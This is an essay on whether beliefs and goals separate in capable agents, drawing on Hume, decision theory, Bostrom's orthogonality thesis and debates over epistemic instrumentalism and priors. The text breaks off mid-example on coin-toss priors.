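# Epistemic norms and the separation of beliefs from goals in capable agents

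## Beliefs, goals and what it means to separate them

Philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence share a simple picture of an agent, which is any person, animal or machine that acts for an end. In this picture, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals it tries to achieve. Someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge will open the fridge, and it takes both the want and the belief to explain why. Evidence can show that a belief is wrong, but observation alone seems unable to show that a goal is wrong. If the division is that sharp, an agent with any goal could keep getting better at finding the truth without changing that goal.

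Finding out the truth involves standards for how much evidence is enough, what to assume before any evidence comes in, and what is worth investigating. Philosophers call these standards epistemic norms, and they look somewhat like values. This raises the questions of whether they blur the division between beliefs and goals, and whether they limit the goals a capable agent can keep as it learns and reflects.

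### Hume on reason and passion

David Hume made the classic case for separating beliefs from goals in the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and can never oppose a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) in directing the will. On his account, reason has two functions: tracing relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt, but the sum matters only because the merchant already wants to settle it. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another does not move us to act if we care about neither. He concluded that reason cannot oppose a passion, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse and reason supplies none.

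Hume added an argument from representation. A belief is a kind of copy, true if it agrees with what it copies and false if it does not. A passion cannot be false, because it copies nothing, and so reason cannot correct it. Hume allowed us to call a desire unreasonable in only two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the agent has chosen means that will not work. If I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, the longing stops when you convince me that it is not, but the mistake was in my judgement of the fruit. Hume held that without such a mistake it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

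Present-day Humeans keep the core of this. Neil Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides it into two propositions. The first is that action requires a desire, and no mental state besides that desire and a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises already include a desire. This second proposition matters more for agents that learn. If it is true, then however many facts an agent learns, it cannot reason from them to a new final goal (something it pursues for its own sake) unless it also reasons from something it already wants.

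### Direction of fit

Hume's contrast between copies and passions has a modern successor, which philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) recounts it, a shopper walks round a shop with a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if the basket doesn't match their own list, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now say that the two lists differ in direction of fit, as beliefs and goals do: beliefs should match the world, while the agent is meant to make the world match its goals.

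The image is easier to grasp than to make precise. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to make it precise by describing the typical causes and effects of beliefs and desires. A belief that it is dry tends to disappear when the agent perceives rain, whereas a desire that it be dry tends to persist and disposes the agent to do something about the rain. Some beliefs and desires don't fit this pattern. A gambler keeps believing in a lucky number through years of losses, so by Smith's test the belief looks like a desire. A fair-weather fan stops wanting the team to win as soon as it falls behind, so the desire looks like a belief.

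Alex Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, concluded that the difference must be normative, lying in what the states give us reason to do and not in what they usually cause. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, reports the resulting definition of desire, on which a state is a desire for some outcome if, when the outcome does not obtain, the state gives the agent a subjective reason to bring it about. This account handles the gambler, who *ought* to give up the belief but doesn't. However, it uses an "ought" to draw the line between belief and desire, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to keep the belief side free of values. Anscombe's own contrast may already have been normative. Frost (2012) reads it as a distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance, both of which presuppose a standard.

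### Probabilities and utilities

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, gives the division a precise form. The agent has a credence P(w) for each state w that the world might be in, a credence being a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It also has a utility function U, which represents how much it values each outcome; U(a, w) is the utility of the outcome that act a produces in state w. The expected-utility rule is to choose the act a with the highest value of

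EU(a) = Σ_w P(w) · U(a, w),

which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. (In this simple form the states do not depend on the act.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, less than the 5 from taking it, so the walker takes the umbrella.

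The walker now looks at a barometer. The credence of 0.6 is a prior, the credence an agent starts from before taking the new evidence into account. The standard rule for revising it is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence excludes, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose the walker's prior was 0.5 for rain with a falling barometer, 0.1 for rain with a rising one, 0.1 for dry weather with a falling one and 0.3 for dry weather with a rising one. The barometer is rising, which leaves 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying both by 2.5 gives 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather. The ratio between them is still one to three because the barometer reading fits both remaining possibilities equally well.

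A second walker has the same credences but enjoys getting soaked, so leaving the umbrella behind is worth 10 to them in rain and 0 in dry weather. Both walkers interpret the barometer in the same way, but they do opposite things both before and after reading it.

| | Credence in rain | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rain, before reading | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | Take |
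| Dislikes rain, after reading | 0.25 | 5 | 7.5 | Leave |
| Enjoys rain, before reading | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | Leave |
| Enjoys rain, after reading | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | Take |

The evidence changed the probabilities P but not the utilities U, and the rule for revising P did not involve U. Examples like this make the most persuasive case for a clean separation of beliefs from goals, but the separation is also a feature of the notation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and utility are independent, and that this assumption is false for evolved creatures because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

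### Orthogonal or oblique

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are independent. His orthogonality thesis is that, with few exceptions, a mind of any level of intelligence could in principle have any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This narrow definition makes the thesis compatible with the view that some preferences are irrational. Derek Parfit, for example, described a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still plan superbly. An agent might likewise be unable to grasp moral truths and be no worse at working out means to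 ends.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right either. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a highly intelligent agent might never form them, or might have standing desires strong enough to override them. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom is explicit that it does not make any particular goal easy to build in. It also has exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally, and defends a version that excludes goals of crippling complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also points out that the thesis is trivially true for a machine with a separately programmed utility function, since a programmer could swap in another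 function. The interesting cases are agents without a separate utility function, which include neural networks and human beings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form is that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. On the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at this as we would be, without any twisted or inefficient thinking. Yudkowsky writes that the strong form would be refuted if a paperclip-maker could keep its goal only through a defect of self-reflection that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and thereby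 limited its intelligence.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. Taylor's alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that agents do not in general divide into a value part that intelligence does not affect and a belief part that converges on the truth. Greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, without bringing every agent to the same values.

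Critics and defenders of orthogonality can easily end up arguing about different claims. The observation about evolved creatures, for instance, doesn't count against the weak form, which requires only that knowledge and goals be separable in one possible design. The observation is more relevant to what kinds of agent evolution, or a similar training process, is likely to produce.

### Three claims inside one

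Saying that beliefs and goals separate cleanly conflates at least three claims. The distinctness claim is that beliefs and goals are two different kinds of state. The uniqueness claim is that there is one correct way to divide an agent's dispositions into beliefs and goals. The independence claim, the most ambitious, is that good epistemic norms can be combined with any final goal, and that the goal will remain stable as the agent learns more, reasons better and reflects on itself.

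Beliefs and goals can be different kinds of thing even if more than one combination of them fits an agent's dispositions. Suppose a walker leaves the umbrella at home. Perhaps the walker has a credence in rain of 0.4 and the utilities from before, with 5 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry and unburdened, so that leaving it is worth 6 against 5. Or perhaps the credence is 0.6 and the walker minds getting wet less. If the utilities are then 4, 2 and 8, leaving it is worth 4.4 against 4. One choice is weak evidence, and further choices might show which description is right. But if two such descriptions fitted everything the walker was disposed to do, uniqueness would fail.

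Suppose a machine stores its credences in one file and its only final goal in another, and the goal is to remain certain that it will never rain. Distinctness and uniqueness hold, because it is clear which file contains beliefs and which contains the goal. Independence fails, because as soon as a barometer falls, the machine must either ignore the evidence or fail at its goal. Armstrong's exclusions would probably cover such a contrived case, but it is still unclear how many less contrived goals have the same problem.

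Distinctness can also fail while something close to independence survives. Bostrom allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, but its makers could still point it at any goal. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) discuss a theory of the brain that also does without this pair of states. The theory, predictive processing, explains perception and action with a web of probabilistic beliefs and no desires. Its critics reply that desires have to come in somewhere, since a creature that aimed only to predict its surroundings could do so perfectly well by sitting in a dark room.

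The independence claim is the closest of the three to the orthogonality thesis, but it is stronger than the thesis's weak form. The weak form is true if a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre goal is possible, even if nearly all such agents would abandon the goal on reflection. The strong form is closer to the independence claim, since Yudkowsky counts any special difficulty in *continuing* to pursue a goal as evidence against that form.

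### The puzzle

Bostrom counts skill at prediction as part of intelligence, and an agent predicts well only if it handles evidence well. The intelligence axis therefore already includes epistemic norms. One such norm is conditionalization, which concerns how credences ought to change and which people often fail to follow. After seeing a hundred black ravens, an agent that conditionalizes may still become either more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on its prior. To learn from experience in the way we consider sensible, it needs a further standard for priors.

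An agent cannot form beliefs without following some standard, and that standard ranks some ways of thinking above others, as values do. So forming beliefs seems to involve something like values, which makes beliefs harder to separate from goals. Yudkowsky's defence of orthogonality relies on there being factual questions that we can settle by observation and other facts, without ranking anything as better or worse. Whether it is raining seems to be such a question, but whether a barometer is *good enough* evidence of rain is harder to classify.

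One response is that following a norm differs from valuing anything. A calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without valuing them, and a program might conditionalize in the same way. This seems right, but somebody or something still had to give the program a particular prior before its first observation. Another response accepts that following epistemic norms involves valuing something, but denies that this threatens the independence claim. If every capable agent had the same modest regard for accuracy, the distinctness claim might be weakened, but final goals could still vary as much as before. The independence claim is at risk only if the standards that make an agent good at finding out facts also bear on what it should want.

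Hume's text also allows another reading. He observed that some desires are so calm that we notice them only by their effects and mistake them for the work of reason. A steady regard for evidence could be one of these calm passions. It would then be one of an agent's goals, and an agent could in principle lack it, though an agent with neither it nor a substitute could hardly be capable.

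## Epistemic norms and where their authority comes from

A regard for evidence might be one of an agent's goals, as Hume's remark about calm passions suggests, or it might come with having beliefs at all. To decide between these views, we need to know which standards we mean, what it takes for an agent to have one, and why anyone should follow them.

### Four kinds of norm

People appeal to epistemic norms all the time, usually without calling them that, as when they warn each other not to jump to conclusions or believe everything on the internet. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard list such advice alongside philosophers' norms, such as believing only what one's evidence supports. Most of these norms concern coherence, fit with evidence, the choice of a prior, or the conduct of inquiry.

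Coherence norms govern how an agent's beliefs fit together. A walker who has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain violates a coherence norm, because the two should sum to 1. If the walker treats credences as fair prices for bets, they will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and lose 20p whether or not it rains.

Coherence does not guarantee fit with evidence. Hannon and Woodard imagine someone who decides, without any evidence, that the number of stars is even. That person could adjust every other belief to match and still would not be justified in being so confident. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to new evidence, so it belongs mainly with the norms of fit.

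Norms for priors concern what to assume before seeing the evidence. One norm favours simple hypotheses. "All ravens are black" and "all ravens are black until next Tuesday and white from then on" fit every raven seen so far equally well. If an agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in the simple claim and 0.001 in the strange one, conditionalization will keep the ratio at 200 to 1 until Tuesday, however many ravens the agent sees.

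Finally, norms of inquiry concern what to investigate, how carefully, and when to stop. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talked himself into believing that an old ship was seaworthy and sent it to sea, where it sank with its passengers. His belief went against the evidence he had, and he also failed to have the ship inspected. An agent could satisfy the norms of coherence, evidence and priors perfectly without ever investigating anything. Goals affect how an agent should inquire because inspecting a ship is an action, and actions serve goals. The other norms are more puzzling because they concern what to think.

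### Conforming, following and endorsing

An agent conforms to a norm if it does what the norm requires, for whatever reason. It follows the norm if it does so because something in the agent applies the norm. It endorses the norm if it takes the norm to be correct and regards its own departures as mistakes.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks the heating circuit. If we count the shape of the strip as a crude belief about the temperature, the belief usually fits the evidence, so the thermostat conforms to a norm. But nothing in it weighs evidence. If someone holds a match under the strip, the heating goes off, and the thermostat cannot discount the match as misleading.

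A calculator has circuits that carry out the steps of addition, so we can say that it follows the rules of arithmetic, though this is a somewhat generous description. If a calculator gives wrong answers whenever a total runs past eight digits, we could say that it follows the rule for addition and sometimes breaks down, or that it perfectly follows another rule, which agrees with addition only up to eight digits. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the machinery alone cannot settle which description is right, and that we rely on what the designer intended. On either description, the calculator doesn't endorse anything, since it doesn't regard its wrong answers as wrong.

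A person can conform to a norm, follow it and endorse it, but these don't always occur together. Someone who guesses correctly conforms to a norm without following it. A student may follow a statistical rule to pass an exam while privately thinking it is nonsense. Many people also fail to follow a norm they endorse. They know that spins of a roulette wheel are independent, but after ten reds they still feel that black is due and bet on it.

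Of the three, only endorsing looks much like valuing. This supports the suggestion that a program could conditionalize the way a calculator adds, without caring about truth. The suggestion is harder to defend for an agent that can revise its own methods. If it considers replacing conditionalization with another rule, it needs a standard for comparing them, and already following conditionalization is not obviously a reason to keep it. Even this agent may not have to endorse a norm, since it might simply follow a further rule for choosing rules, but that rule would then do much of what we expect values to do.

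### Does belief aim at truth?

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to value truth separately, because a concern with truth is part of what makes a state a belief. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth and that this is why we cannot believe at will. Suppose someone offers me a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even. However much I want the money, I can't form the belief for that reason. I would know I had acquired it regardless of whether it was true, so I could hardly go on treating it as my view about the stars.

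David Velleman, in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), asked what distinguishes belief from other ways of treating a claim as true. A child at play imagines that a box is a boat, and a mathematician assumes a claim in order to refute it. Velleman argues that a state counts as a belief because something regulates it with the aim of getting at the truth. That regulator could be the believer's own intention or a part of their cognitive system that works without their attention. Nishi Shah's *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003) starts instead from deliberation. When I ask myself whether to believe that it is raining, the question immediately becomes whether it *is* raining. Shah explains this by arguing that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, so that to think of a state as a belief is already to think that it is correct only if true.

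The aim of belief could therefore be an intention, a function or a standard, and only an intention would be a goal of the believer. Selim Berker's course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) includes an argument from the philosopher Thomas Kelly against treating these as the same. I have a heart, and the aim of any heart is to pump blood, but it does not follow that I aim to have a heart that pumps blood. I probably do have that aim, because I want to stay alive. A frog's heart has the same function, but the frog presumably has no aims concerning it.

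We trade ordinary goals against each other, and for enough money most people would give up most of theirs. But no amount of money seems able to make someone believe something directly. I could change a belief indirectly by paying a hypnotist, though for it to work I would probably have to forget why I had done it. Wishful thinking is common, but it tends to work only while we don't notice it.

It seems best, then, to treat the truth aim as a function or a standard, so that the belief side of an agent includes something normative but no extra goal. This does not explain everything we want from epistemic norms. Kelly also pointed out that I can have excellent evidence for a claim I have no belief about yet. The evidence still seems to give me a reason to believe it, even though there is no existing belief whose aim could provide that reason.

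### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a different difficulty. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a new premise, C, and then asks why it must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The list of premises grows forever, and the Tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

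The usual moral is that a rule of inference cannot always be another of the agent's beliefs. It cannot always be another goal either, for the same reason. Suppose the Tortoise adopts the goal of believing whatever follows from A and B, and grants that Z follows. It still has to get from that goal and that belief to believing Z, and it can refuse to, as it did before. Giving it a further goal of doing whatever serves its goals would not help, because it could refuse to act on that goal too.

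At some point an agent has to move from one state to another without consulting anything further. In the umbrella example, one table lists the walker's credences and another lists the utilities. Neither table contains conditionalization or the expected-utility rule, and adding these rules to a table would not apply them. A computer can store a rule as data, but a processor still has to run it. So how an agent thinks and acts may depend on its dispositions to move between states as well as on its beliefs and goals.

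A defender of the simple picture can reply that these dispositions are part of the beliefs themselves. If someone claims to accept A and B but is never at all inclined to infer Z, we may doubt that they understand or believe the premises. I find this convincing for elementary logic, but less so for learning from experience. Two people can agree that a hundred ravens have been black and disagree about the next one, without either misunderstanding what they believe. We could treat their disagreement as a difference in priors, and so in beliefs, but that would not account for the disposition to update those priors by conditionalizing on evidence.

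### Norms as tools

Even if a norm works as a disposition, we can ask why an agent should have that disposition and not another. Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms bind an agent only because following them serves its aims. W. V. Quine expressed this view when he called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering". An engineer who knows what load a bridge has to carry can say how it ought to be built without a theory of ultimate value. Similarly, if we want true beliefs or good predictions, it is a factual question which ways of thinking produce them.

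Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, asks where the goal behind epistemic norms comes from. He rejects the answer that "justified" just means something good, because another culture might use words of praise for beliefs formed in quite different ways, and knowing what our own words mean wouldn't tell us whose ways to adopt. He also rejects appeals to a love of truth or science, because not everyone has one.

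Kornblith also rejects Stephen Stich's proposal that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they promote everything we value for its own sake, such as health and happiness. Suppose someone buying a toaster values a good piece of toast at 10 and a burnt one at 0. The cheaper toaster works half the time, so it is worth 5. The better one works nine times in ten, so it is worth 9, or 7 after subtracting 2 for its higher price. A way of thinking that produces cheerful beliefs might lead the buyer to think that the cheaper toaster works eight times in ten. They would then value it at 8 and choose it, getting 5 instead of 7. Because it leads to bad choices like this one, such a way of thinking is bad at producing cheer. The buyer could not reliably discover the problem by reviewing their own way of thinking, because the same bias would affect the review.

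Kornblith concludes that whatever we care about, we need accurate beliefs about what our options will lead to and about what we want. Anyone with desires therefore has a reason to favour ways of thinking that lead to truth, and the standards for judging those ways of thinking must be kept independent of most of what we value. Truth comes first, but it is not the only consideration, because a perfectly accurate method that took too long would be useless.

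The argument assumes that a mind designed for happiness would produce mostly false beliefs. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, points out that a cleverer design would produce accurate beliefs about toasters, oncoming cars and steep drops, and flattering beliefs about one's own popularity. The toaster example doesn't count against such a design. McGrath says it is an empirical question whether a mind could keep the flattering beliefs from distorting the useful ones. The answer may well differ between a human and a machine whose designer can keep its beliefs in separate compartments.

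Skipper sets out another worry in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*. On many theories, what it is rational to do depends partly on what it is rational to believe. If believing rationally is itself a matter of doing what serves one's aims, the explanation seems circular. The toaster argument avoids the most obvious version of this circle because it depends on the actual effects of beliefs, not the effects the agent rationally expects. But an agent deciding which way of thinking to adopt would have to form expectations before it had settled how to form them.

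### Truths nobody wants

Kelly's main objection to instrumentalism, made in 2003, is that evidence can give us reason to believe something even when believing it serves none of our goals. Kelly had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and no other goal that a true belief about it would serve. Yet strong evidence that Russell was left-handed would give Kelly just as much reason to believe it as it would give someone who had gone looking for the answer. There are also truths we would rather not know. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* adapts an example of Kelly's about the ending of a film. Max has missed the finale of a favourite series and plans to watch the repeat tonight, but a colleague comes in shouting that one of the characters dies. Max now has every reason to believe this, even though he desperately wants not to know it.

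If Kelly is right, evidence supplies categorical reasons, which apply to an agent whatever it wants. One reply is that everyone wants the truth on every question, but sometimes wants other things more. That might fit Max, who presumably likes knowing things in general, but not the case of Russell's left hand, where there is no competing desire to outweigh the supposed interest in truth.

Another reply is that any falsehood might cause trouble eventually. Mark Schroeder suggested, without committing himself to the idea, that a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead to other mistakes and finally to trouble buying a pair of shoes. Hannon and Woodard are unpersuaded. They argue that someone who believes on a whim that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass is open to criticism now, whether or not the error ever causes practical trouble.

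Instrumentalists can also defend the general policy of following evidence rather than each belief. Hannon and Woodard object that we have no reason to follow a usually reliable map when we have good grounds to think it will lead us astray. McGrath's objection seems stronger to me. If I move my car a few feet from the drive to a quiet street, my only reason to wear a seat belt is that it is a good habit, and mild discomfort would outweigh that reason. But if I think the cat is outside and then see it asleep on the bookshelf, I have an overwhelming reason to change my mind. That reason seems to come from seeing the cat, not from the benefits of being someone who believes what they see.

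Other instrumentalists look for aims beyond those the agent has. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, describe Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's view that evidence by itself only permits belief. An agent ought to believe what the evidence supports only if it has practical reasons to want the truth on that question, as I would if my lawn treatment might be poisoning the neighbourhood. On this view, ignoring evidence about Russell's hands is not a fault. This seems right about someone who drops the question, but less so about Max, who hasn't dropped it.

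Michelle Dyke traces the authority of epistemic norms to the aims of social groups. A group that wants to find things out will have standards for how its members form beliefs, and members have reason to follow those standards even when they personally gain nothing. Hannon and Woodard defend a related view, on which shared rules of inquiry make it possible for people to rely on what others tell them. They give the example of Alexei, who has good evidence that his wife is having an affair but convinces himself that she is faithful because he knows that believing otherwise would end the marriage. On their view, he does something wrong even though he benefits, because he breaks a rule that serves everyone.

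Appealing to a group's aims instead of an individual's has a drawback, because groups can also benefit from false beliefs. A company may do best if all its staff sincerely believe that a dangerous product is safe. An instrumentalist could appeal to the aims of a larger group, such as the company's customers or humanity, but would then have to explain why those aims bind an employee who doesn't share them.

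### What survey participants thought

Philosophers on both sides usually assume that people share Kelly's verdict. Müller and Díaz tested this in two surveys in the United States. Participants read a short story about someone who comes across a fact they don't care about, such as the official state beverage of Delaware (milk). They answered questions about whether the character really was indifferent and well informed, and then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements such as "Nancy ought to believe" the fact.

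About 58 per cent of participants in each survey (109 of 189 in the first and 174 of 301 in the second) gave at least one answer that conflicted with the story's set-up. More than a third in each survey said that the character preferred true beliefs to false ones on the subject, although the story was meant to exclude this. The participants whom Müller and Díaz kept for analysis tended to agree with Kelly. Their average rating for "ought to believe" was about 5.5 in the first survey and 5.6 in the second, well above the neutral 4.

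The surveys also included statements representing the replies. When Müller and Díaz considered these statements together, only one predicted whether participants thought the character ought to believe the fact. This was the statement that the character *should* prefer, or come to prefer, believing in line with the available information. In the first survey, the statements about bad decisions and further false beliefs, which represented Kornblith's and Schroeder's replies, were not significantly related to that judgement. In the second survey, the statement about the group's values was not significantly related to it either.

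This gives some support to instrumentalists who appeal to aims that agents ought to have. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because saying that someone should prefer to believe in line with the information is close to saying that they should believe it. Participants may have agreed with both claims for the same reason, which needn't have been instrumental. People's trouble imagining true indifference seems more informative. Perhaps the verdict about Russell's hand comes easily to us partly because we find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't care about truth at all.

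### What a norm requires and why it binds

Côté-Bouchard argues that two theories share the name "epistemic instrumentalism". On the first, which is about the content of epistemic norms, being epistemically rational consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths. On the second, which is about the source of their authority, we have reason to conform to epistemic norms, whatever they require, because doing so serves our ends. Someone could accept either without the other. For example, a religious person might be an instrumentalist about the source but not the content, holding that the norms are God's commands about what to believe and that we have reason to obey them because we want to get to heaven.

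On the theory about content, a way of thinking is *epistemically* rational, and not merely prudent, because it serves an epistemic end. If Max has no such end, pointing to another end he has, like keeping his job, or arguing that following evidence is a good policy over a lifetime, could show only that believing his colleague is useful. A defender of the theory about source can give both replies, because that theory allows any end to count.

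The theory about content also has a problem with trade-offs. Suppose a scientist would win a large grant by believing something baseless, and would use the money to discover a thousand truths. If rational belief is whatever best promotes true belief, the baseless belief looks rational, but it plainly isn't. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) argues that because such trade-offs are implausible, we shouldn't ground what we ought to believe in the value of true belief.

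Kelly's examples make a strong case that the content of epistemic norms does not depend on what we want, but a weaker case that these norms have authority over us. By the standard of evidence, Max should believe that the character dies, whatever his plans for the evening. But etiquette also has rules that apply to people who don't care about it, and we can admit that someone has broken one while doubting that they had any real reason to keep it. To resist this comparison, Kelly's side needs the further intuition that someone who ignores evidence is failing to respond to reasons, not just breaking a code. I share that intuition about the cat on the bookshelf, but I am less sure of it than of what the standard requires.

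### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street goes further than the instrumentalists who try to accommodate Kelly's intuition, and denies that any reasons for belief are independent of our attitudes. Her example in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009) is that every tiger encountered so far has been carnivorous, which seems to be a reason to believe the next one will be too. A realist about epistemic reasons thinks this would be a reason whatever anyone valued. Street argues against realism with a dilemma about the nature of belief, which Berker sets out step by step in another handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011).

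The dilemma depends on a view related to Shah's, that a person believes a claim only if they treat considerations that bear on its truth as reasons for or against believing it. Suppose the realist accepts this. Street then introduces Ben, who agrees that the moon's lack of water makes intelligent life there unlikely, but thinks the only reason for or against believing anything about it is how amusing the belief would be. Ben announces that there is intelligent life on the moon. On this view, he doesn't believe what he says, so he isn't wrong about his reasons for belief and has just stopped having beliefs on the subject. Street concludes that if nobody who has beliefs can go badly wrong about what counts as a reason for them, the truth about what counts as a reason depends on believers' attitudes after all.

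If the realist instead rejects this account of belief, then believers could have treated anything as a reason, and we need to explain why we treat the right things as reasons. Evolution explains why we expect the future to resemble the past, since creatures that predicted badly tended to die young. But this explanation depends only on what helped our ancestors survive, not on any independent fact about what they *ought* to have believed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the habits evolution gave us matched such facts. Street raises the same problem for a realist who says that whether one fact makes another likely is itself a normative question.

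Berker replies that Ben can be mistaken. Ben could treat evidence about philosophy as a reason for his philosophical beliefs, and conclude from it that facts about water are no reason to believe anything about the moon. He would have no beliefs about life on the moon, but he would have a real and mistaken belief about reasons. This reply seems right, but it works only because Ben is eccentric about a single subject. If he refused to treat evidence as a reason for believing anything, he would have no beliefs at all, mistaken or not, and Street's argument would apply again.

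On the evolutionary side, Berker objects that a realist need not choose between coincidence and a causal influence of normative facts on our ancestors, because reasons could be connected to likelihoods in some other way. If a fact is a reason *because* it makes a claim more likely, a creature that evolved to respond to likelihoods would be responding to reasons too. Street would ask how we know about that connection, but it makes the match look less like luck. Daan Evers, in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), also defends realism, and argues that neither side of the dilemma is a serious problem for it. I think the evolutionary side is the weaker of the two, because with belief, unlike morality, our ancestors so often survived by getting things right.

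### Force and content

Which of these views is correct matters fairly little for the separation of beliefs from goals. If instrumentalism about the source of epistemic norms is true, the norms get their force from an agent's goals, but their content hardly depends on what those goals are. A paperclip-maker and a famine-relief charity both need to know what their actions will lead to, so both have reason to be coherent and to follow the evidence. They will investigate different things, and there might be an exception when a false belief happens to serve a goal. Otherwise, the standards stay the same when the goals change, which is roughly what someone who wants to keep beliefs separate from goals would hope for.

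The exceptions matter most for goals that concern the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to remain certain that it will never rain. When the barometer falls, an instrumentalist can find no reason for the machine to heed it, because doing so would defeat that goal. On the rival view, the falling barometer gives the machine a reason to expect rain whatever its goals are, and the machine is wrong to ignore it.

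Views that base the standard on the nature of belief fall somewhere between these. If having beliefs means treating evidence as a reason to believe, the standard applies to any agent that has beliefs, even if nobody gives it the goal of truth. An agent could escape the standard only by giving up its beliefs, and without them it could hardly pursue any complex goal.

If Kelly is right, a reasoner is subject to a standard that it did not choose and cannot escape by changing its desires. Not all reasons would then come from desires, which raises the question of whether there are reasons of the same kind for having one goal rather than another. This doesn't by itself make beliefs and goals harder to tell apart, because a categorical standard for beliefs can still concern only beliefs, and a paperclip-maker could fully meet it.

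## Whether starting assumptions are beliefs or preferences

Even if evidence gives every reasoner the same reasons for belief, people who share all their evidence can reach different conclusions because they started from different priors. Evidence can't determine those starting priors, and a free choice made before any evidence seems more like a preference than a belief.

### Ten heads in a row

Three people watch a coin land heads ten times in a row, and each gives a credence that the next toss will be heads. The first knew nothing about the coin and treated every possible bias as equally likely. Under this uniform prior, the credence is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, which gives 11/12 after ten heads. The second has handled many coins, nearly all of them fair, and started with a prior equivalent to having already seen 100 heads and 100 tails. Their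 credence is 110/210, or about 0.52.

The third person sets their credence in heads by a counter-inductive rule, adding one to the number of *tails* so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. Their credence in another head is 1/12, so they are almost sure the next toss will be tails.

This looks absurd, but it is perfectly coherent. Before the first toss, the first and third people had these credences in the possible results of two tosses:

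| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Counter-inductive prior | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

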